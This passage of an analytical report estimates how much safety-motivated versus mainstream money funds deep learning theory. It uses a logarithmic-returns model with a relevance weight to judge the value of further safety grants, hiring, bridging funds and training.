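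That definition follows the content rule, described in "Double counting and other sources of error", whereas the ratio table follows the motive rule. An NSF-funded paper on why neural networks generalize could count as safety research for ETO, though the grant behind it is mainstream. If half of the $25.6 million in mainstream theory funding for 2025 moved to the safety side for this reason, the ratio would fall from 7.5 to 0.8:

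$12.8 million / ($3.4 million + $12.8 million) ≈ 0.8

A more recent count gives a much higher share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 as safety papers. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The 8.3% does not contradict ETO's 2%, which covers all AI articles rather than only papers accepted at selective conferences.

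The same analysis also checked whether safety papers had a connection to a known safety organization or funder, which is closer to the motive rule. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did. If the 8.3% corresponds to 999 safety papers, the conferences accepted about 12,000 papers in all, and the 150 are about one in 80. Counting safety papers by these connections instead of by topic therefore makes the safety side more than six times smaller. The 150 is a lower bound, because the search used a limited list of organizations and probably missed about 10% of connections.

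Neither paper count can be narrowed to deep learning theory. The conference analysis sorts safety papers into 17 subjects, none of which is learning theory. Work on singular learning theory would probably be classed under interpretability, the largest subject with 657 papers, or not be counted as safety work. A paper that took one student a month also counts the same as one that used a year of a company's computing.

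Publication policy further distorts such counts for AI companies. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of posts fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Readers objected that the collection missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that the companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. A company can therefore raise its apparent safety share by keeping more of its other research secret.

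### A published comparison in money

Published comparisons in money are rarer. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* comes closest to the comparison in this report. Its best guess is that academic funders outside effective altruism, a movement that supplies much safety philanthropy, contribute about $1 million to AI safety in a normal year, within a range from $220,000 to $64 million. The major safety funds gave about $80 million in 2023, so academic funding was about one-eightieth of theirs by the best guess and four-fifths at the top of the range.

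The estimate for 2023 rises to $11 million because of a $10 million NSF program on safe learning systems. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of that program, so about $2.5 million of the $11 million is philanthropic money. Without it, academic funding comes to about a tenth of what the safety funds gave.

On these numbers, mainstream funding is smaller than safety-motivated funding, whereas for deep learning theory in 2025 it was larger. The *Overview* counts a mainstream grant only if the research is about safety, so it leaves out almost all the theorists whom NSF pays to study neural networks for their own sake. Its safety total includes all the technical and policy work that the safety funds support, and the science of deep learning was a small part of that work.

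## What the ratio implies for the next safety dollar

At the 2026 rate of spending, the next dollar a safety funder gives to the science of deep learning achieves less than it would have in 2025. How much less depends on how useful mainstream research is for safety. In a simple model, the next dollar achieves 28% as much as it would have in 2025 if a mainstream dollar does a tenth as much for safety as a safety-motivated dollar, and 69% as much if the two are equally useful.

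### The argument from neglectedness

Philanthropists often look for causes that other funders neglect. They reason that the first researchers in a field take the most promising problems, so later money pays for harder or less valuable ones. A dollar should then achieve more in a field that receives $5 million a year than in one that receives $500 million, provided the two fields matter equally and are equally easy to advance.

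Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gave this argument a mathematical form. His post concerns areas with many disparate, one-off problems, and a research field is his main example. He proposed that benefits in such areas grow with the logarithm of the resources:

B = k log R + constant

B stands for the benefits and R for the resources invested. The number k is larger for fields that matter more or advance more easily. Every doubling of R brings the same benefit, and the value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve:

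dB/dR = k / R

If resources double, the next dollar is worth half as much.

The evidence for the law comes from fields whose budgets grew exponentially, where it predicts steady progress. Cotton-Barratt points out that new drug approvals in the US have accumulated at a roughly constant pace while spending on them grew exponentially, though he allows that other causes may contribute. Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries and proposed the law in 1978.

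Cotton-Barratt also shows how to use a field's record to estimate the value of extra money. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3% increase buys about 0.6 months. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress for deep learning theory, so k is unknown. The model can still compare the value of a dollar at two levels of spending.

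### Adding mainstream money to the model

Cotton-Barratt's formula treats a field's resources as a single sum. A safety funder has to decide how much of the mainstream money belongs in that sum, and the relevance weight w, a number from 0 to 1, expresses this. It is the share of a mainstream dollar's value that counts toward safety. If S is annual safety-motivated spending and M is annual mainstream spending, then

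value of the next safety dollar ∝ 1 / (S + wM)

In a hypothetical field with M = $60 million and w = 0.1, raising S from $5 million to $50 million raises the effective total S + wM from $11 million to $56 million. The next dollar is then worth 11/56, or about a fifth, of what it was worth before. The table repeats the calculation for other weights, with spending in millions of dollars.

| Relevance weight w | S + wM when S = 5 | S + wM when S = 50 | Value of the next dollar after the rise |
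|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 56 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 80 | 44% |
| 1 | 65 | 110 | 59% |

The law may not hold for a field this young. Cotton-Barratt says that it breaks down at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in young fields the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total number of contributors. If benefits grow with the square root of resources, returns in the example fall to 44% instead of 20%.

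Annual spending is also only a proxy for a field's total investment so far. The proxy works if the two grow at the same rate, but Resolution's grant made annual safety spending jump. If safety funders had put $8 million into the science of deep learning by the end of 2025, and mainstream funders $125 million into the theory, the effective stock at w = 0.1 was $20.5 million. The middle estimates for 2026 would add $21.3 million a year. The value of the next dollar would then fall to 49% of its end-2025 level after one year, and would take about two and a half years to reach the 28% calculated from annual spending. A funder deciding in 2026 therefore has more time than the annual figures suggest.

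### Why the relevance weight matters more than the ratio

A ratio of 12 can describe a field with $5 million of safety money and $60 million of mainstream money, or one with $50 million and $600 million. The next safety dollar is worth ten times as much in the smaller field, whatever weight w mainstream money is given. If w is zero, mainstream spending doesn't affect that dollar's value.

In the formula, w and M appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect, but w is less certain. Estimates of mainstream spending (M) for 2025 run from $13.8 million to $49.1 million, a factor of 3.6, while w could be almost anything between 0 and 1. With S at $3.4 million and w at 0.1, going from the low to the high estimate of M cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of 1.7. With S unchanged and M at $25.6 million, raising w from 0.05 to 1 cuts it by a factor of 6.2.

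For 2026, the amount of safety funding, S, is a bigger unknown than either. At w = 0.1, the answer varies by a factor of nearly five across the range for S. But large safety funders know their own budgets and grant terms far better than outsiders do, so their main unknown is w.

The weight also affects how deep learning theory compares with other safety research. Suppose another area receives $20 million a year from safety funders and has no mainstream counterpart. With the 2026 middle estimates, if w is 0.1, theory has to be 7% more important or tractable than that area to deserve the next dollar. If w is 1, it has to be more than twice as important or tractable.

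There is a good historical case for a high w. Murfet told Filan that Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators had developed singular learning theory over about 20 years. Watanabe also introduced the local learning coefficient, which Timaeus uses to study networks. It measures how many independent ways of changing the parameters affect the loss near a solution. If the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, the coefficient is 5. If the loss no longer depends on two of the ten variables, the coefficient is 4, and the theory treats the solution as simpler. Safety funders did not have to pay for this mathematics, which already existed when they began supporting Timaeus in 2023.

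The example was chosen with hindsight, since it is the one branch of statistics that a safety group adopted. It can even support a low w. Murfet said that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's group had studied this branch's account of learning in depth. He and his colleagues had been exploring how it might apply to deep learning for only three or four years, and to alignment for less. The theorems were therefore available for most of two decades without contributing to safety.

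Murfet was also unsure in 2024 whether the theory's predictions about abrupt transitions matter for very large models. The theorems describe Bayesian statistics as the amount of data grows, and their extension to gradient descent was not rigorous. His group's evidence came from transformers with about three million parameters, whose training divided into four or five stages, most of which did not show up in the overall loss. If results from small models do not carry over to large ones, most mainstream theory deserves a low weight, since it often studies even simpler networks. Safety-funded theory would lose value for the same reason, so doubts about scale lower k as well as w.

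The history of singular learning theory also raises a doubt about the formula itself. Adding S and wM treats the two kinds of research as substitutes. If safety researchers mainly turn mainstream theorems into usable tools, the two are complements, and more mainstream research makes the next safety dollar more valuable. A formula for that case is

B = k S^0.3 M^0.3

where the exponents are illustrative. When S rises from 5 to 50, the next safety dollar again falls to a fifth of its value. But when M doubles, the next safety dollar gains 23%, whereas at S = 5, M = 60 and w = 0.1 the additive formula has it losing 35%.

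A funder could get a cheap first estimate of w by drawing 100 mainstream-funded theory papers at random and asking safety researchers which they would have paid for. If they picked ten, and all 100 papers cost about the same, the estimate would be about 0.1. The researchers would miss papers that become useful decades later, as Watanabe's did.

### Dedicated organizations

Resolution argues for putting many lines of alignment research into one large organization. It says that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models, and that automating research takes more engineering than a small nonprofit can easily pay for.

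It also expects research areas to fill gaps in one another. For example, theorists may prove that debate between two AI systems is safe at equilibrium, where neither system can gain by changing its strategy. That proof is useless if practical training never reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory could help predict whether it does. Researchers in one building can exchange such ideas every day, while separate organizations might do so every six months, or only six times in three years.

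AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced unreleased models with outside groups that lack strong security, and a large organization can spread the cost of security over more projects. Resolution wants to stay outside the companies so that it can speak up if it finds only evidence that alignment is hard.

In the model's terms, Resolution is claiming that safety-motivated theory is still too small for diminishing returns to have set in. That would fit Cotton-Barratt's exception for the start of a field, but there is no track record yet to test the claim against. The main risk of concentration is that one leadership's mistakes affect most of the field. Resolution's research directors have autonomy, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they will all report to one of the founders, Geoffrey Irving, and for now depend on one funder.

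The value of another dollar to such an organization depends on whom it hires. On the earlier assumptions, about 24 of Resolution's staff would work on the science of deep learning by around 2028, and eight of those positions correspond to Timaeus's staff. Suppose that of the other 16, eight leave mainstream theory posts, four leave other safety groups and four come from outside both. The four from other safety groups add nobody to the field, and each of the eight theorists adds only 1 − w, because their earlier work already had some value for safety:

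8 × (1 − w) + 4 = 11.2 researchers if w = 0.1, or 8 if w = 0.5

Paying sixteen salaries would therefore add the equivalent of 8 to 11 safety researchers, or 12 if universities fill the vacant posts with equally good theorists.

Part of Resolution's grant already depends on hiring success, so additional money might go unspent until it hires more people. Smaller theory groups may be able to use the money sooner, and Resolution says it will encourage funders to support them.

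### Drawing academics toward safety questions

A safety funder can also pay professors to take up safety questions where they are. The best evidence on what this costs comes from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but also sets aside money for narrow subjects such as treatments for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these targeted competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

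In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction by looking at which scientists chose to enter competitions that each offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Some scientists' earlier work was much closer to a competition's subject than others', so he could infer how much more money scientists wanted for working further from their own topic. A scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, which is common in his data. None of NIH's common grants is that large.

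Even a small change in research direction is expensive. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers's online appendix illustrates that distance with a scientist whose latest project was a monkey trial of a Zika vaccine. Projects about one standard deviation away include a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a monkey trial of a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

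If the fourfold figure held for a theorist with an average NSF grant of $192,400 a year, a small change of topic would cost an extra $577,000 a year, close to the estimated $600,000 for employing a researcher full-time at a leading AI company. The Alignment Project gives its projects at most £450,000 on average, about a seventh of Myers's $4 million.

Theorists can probably be persuaded to change research topics for less money than biologists. Myers's appendix divides the obstacles to switching into equipment and less tangible things such as specialized knowledge and preferences. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, while a mathematician needs little more than a computer. But a mathematician's specialized knowledge is just as hard to replace, and nobody seems to have repeated the study for mathematics or computer science.

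Funders can pay less by choosing people whose work is already close to a safety question. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's paper, reports that a grant's similarity to a researcher's past work affects the decision to apply much more than money does. Being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The Alignment Project's grant to Silverstein and Ganguli for work on optimizers looks like this kind of choice, since Ganguli already studies how networks learn.

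The drawback is that researchers close to the target might have done much of the work anyway. Let r be the share of a grant that pays for safety research the theorist would otherwise not have done, and suppose that the rest pays for more of the theorist's usual work. Each dollar then adds

r + (1 − r)w

to the effective total. With r = 0.3, that is 37 cents if w is 0.1 and 65 cents if w is 0.5.

Myers's results are less discouraging than the price alone suggests. In the 2018 abstract, Myers reported that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. The published version adds that more productive scientists seem to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

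Evidence on whether scientists do good work after they change direction is mixed. According to a referee's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the paper under review shows that research has less impact the further scientists go from their past focus. The referee thought the paper neglected the benefits of moving and other explanations, such as when the rewards arrive. *Become a better you* (2021) found the opposite, that scientists who changed direction more saw larger gains in citations per paper. It considered whether they had moved to popular fields, where the average paper gets more citations, but reports a strong positive correlation in all cases. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though, and a theorist who turned to AI safety might gain them without doing better research.

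### Replacing lost public grants

NSF made far fewer new grants in fiscal 2026, so a safety funder could step in for theorists who lost theirs. If the theorist carries on as before, a replacement dollar buys only w dollars' worth of safety research. It buys even less if the theorist would have found the money elsewhere. With p as the chance of that, the gain is

w × (1 − p)

At w = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a replacement dollar is worth five cents.

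Some evidence suggests that p is high. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that funders compete to support good researchers, so an applicant who is turned down for one grant shifts to another source.

That result describes individuals who lost out while most grants continued. When a whole budget shrinks, many researchers look for other money at once. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014) examines biomedical research funding when federal budgets were growing and when they were tighter. While NIH's budget was doubling, from 1998 to 2003, each federal dollar brought in an additional $0.26 from other sources. In the tighter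 years from 2006, research-intensive, PhD-granting universities used other money to keep their spending stable, but total research funding fell at less research-intensive institutions.

*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) covers 26 science fields at US universities from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding for a field at a university rose by 1%, nonprofit funding rose by about 0.41% and industry funding by 0.47%. The effect in dollars is modest because federal budgets are so much larger. For an average life sciences field at a public university, an extra $224,000 of federal money came with about $12,800 from nonprofits, or about six cents per federal dollar.

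Lanahan and colleagues found no robust relationship between federal and other funding for mathematics and computer science as a whole. But among the quarter of those departments with the largest research budgets, a 1% rise in federal money was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit money and a 1.21% rise in industry money. Many deep learning theorists probably work in such departments. If the pattern also holds when federal money falls, nonprofits would cut back there in step with NSF instead of filling the gap. Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money causes the other funding, and their data end years before the current cuts.

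Kritika Agarwal, writing for the Association of American Universities, concludes that universities have little capacity to replace the funding lost to large federal cuts. She reports that they spent $30.2 billion of their own money on research in fiscal 2024, more than businesses, charitable foundations or state governments gave them. The association represents research universities and has an interest in preventing the cuts, but her conclusion agrees with that of Lanahan and colleagues.

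These studies all examine how other funders respond to public money. None of them measures whether a safety funder's grants lead NSF to give less, which the funder also needs to know. The most likely effect is that a theorist with a safety grant applies to NSF less often. If the application would have gone to a labeled program such as MFAI, the money goes to another theorist and stays in the field. If it would have gone to a general statistics program, the money may go to unrelated research.

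The strongest reason to replace lost grants is to keep people. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university spending records to earnings and tax data. In laboratories that depended on a single NIH grant, a funding interruption of more than 30 days made staff three percentage points more likely to be no longer working in the US, a 40% increase. About half of those who stopped working in the US because of an interruption appear to have left the country for good and were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs.

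Short bridging grants are therefore a better use of safety money than full replacement. Suppose a group has five people and an average NSF grant, and a safety funder covers three months between awards for $48,100. If that prevents the whole effect, it keeps 0.15 people working in the US:

$48,100 / (5 × 0.03) ≈ $321,000 per person kept

$321,000 / 0.5 ≈ $641,000 per permanent departure prevented

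The second figure is about what it costs to employ a senior safety researcher for one year, and it could buy a whole research career. But most of that career would go into mainstream theory, so its value to safety still depends on w.

### Training and the shortage of senior researchers

Money for training adds little research at first, because students need years to become independent. The closest evidence on its effects is an earlier version of Jacob and Lefgren's NIH study, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, which also covered postdoctoral fellowships. A fellowship led to about one additional publication in five years, the same as a standard research grant, but this was an increase of about 20% for a beginner. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier, a three-year fellowship would cost $450,000, about a quarter of the $1.7 million grant. These results are a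 limited guide to safety funding, because papers are a poor measure of safety progress and NIH fellows stay in established fields with plenty of supervisors.

Timaeus wrote in its 2023 launch announcement that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors. It expected young researchers to eventually fill those roles, but it thought the problem was too urgent to wait, so it planned to recruit established scientists through shared projects in mathematics and physics. Resolution admits that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage.

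If a field has ten senior researchers and each can mentor two juniors, it can train 20 at a time. If a new organization hires five of the ten and takes on no one who needs much mentoring, that number falls to ten, even though research output may rise in the meantime. Resolution says that healthy sciences depend on strong contact between generations, and it is talking to several alignment theory organizations that focus on training people.

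Some barriers to entry are cheap to lower. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who change discipline are disadvantaged even in doctoral admissions, before they have a reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. A funder could pay safety researchers to supervise short projects by mathematics and physics students and then write their recommendations. Students who switched were also less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work, so funders of a training program should expect some students to leave.

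Whether training is worth more than hiring depends largely on how soon the research has to be finished. Resolution believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within the next few years. If so, a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 and finishes in 2031 might be too late. With 15 years, the same student could spend ten as an independent researcher and train others. A funder that wants more mentoring soon can pay for it directly, for instance by covering a professor's teaching so that the professor can supervise safety projects.

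### The objection that theory speeds up AI capabilities

One objection to funding deep learning theory is that a better explanation of how networks learn could help companies build more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to solve the safety problems the funding is meant to address. The concern is reasonable given Resolution's own plans. Resolution hopes that better understanding will improve post-training, the stage in which companies turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Companies could use that understanding to make their models more capable as well as safer.

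Timaeus acknowledged in 2023 that progress in its field could accelerate capabilities in the medium term, and said it was seeking advice and would set up procedures to handle the risk. When a commenter asked whether it would stop publishing by default, it replied that it was already making that decision project by project. At the time, it judged that the projects it was prioritizing posed no significant risk.

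It also answered a related worry, that recruiting scientists into alignment would produce more capabilities research. It argued that scientists will take an interest anyway as the risks of AI become more visible, and that outreach affects when they start and what they work on. This is a good defense of outreach, but it does not address the effect of publishing a particular result.

Resolution, where Timaeus's researchers now work, has moved toward openness. It intends to publish quickly and openly by default, subject to a dual-use review of whether others could use the results to cause harm. It says openness makes collaboration with other organizations more productive. It is unknown how strict the review will be or how it will treat tools for automating research, which could speed up capabilities work as readily as alignment work.

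Another reply follows from the logarithmic model. The same dollar adds to both the safety total and the capabilities total, and the capabilities total is vastly larger. Anthropic alone was spending on computing at a rate of $17.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, although part of that served customers. The $14.4 million a year that Resolution might spend on the science of deep learning is 0.08% of that amount. Even if all of Resolution's work were equally useful for capabilities, it would raise the safety total by a far greater proportion than the capabilities total.

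The weakness of this reply is that computing budgets and ideas are not interchangeable. One good idea about how to train networks could save a company more than the research behind it cost, and theorists try to come up with such ideas. The comparison is reassuring about the average dollar of theory spending, but much less so about a rare breakthrough.

When mainstream theory is highly relevant to safety, it is probably because the knowledge is general, and capabilities researchers can also use general knowledge about training. Research on questions that only safety researchers ask, such as whether training's preference for simple solutions could favor deceptive ones, has a lower relevance weight w and fewer obvious commercial uses. A funder worried about advancing capabilities would therefore choose much the same projects as one looking for neglected work.
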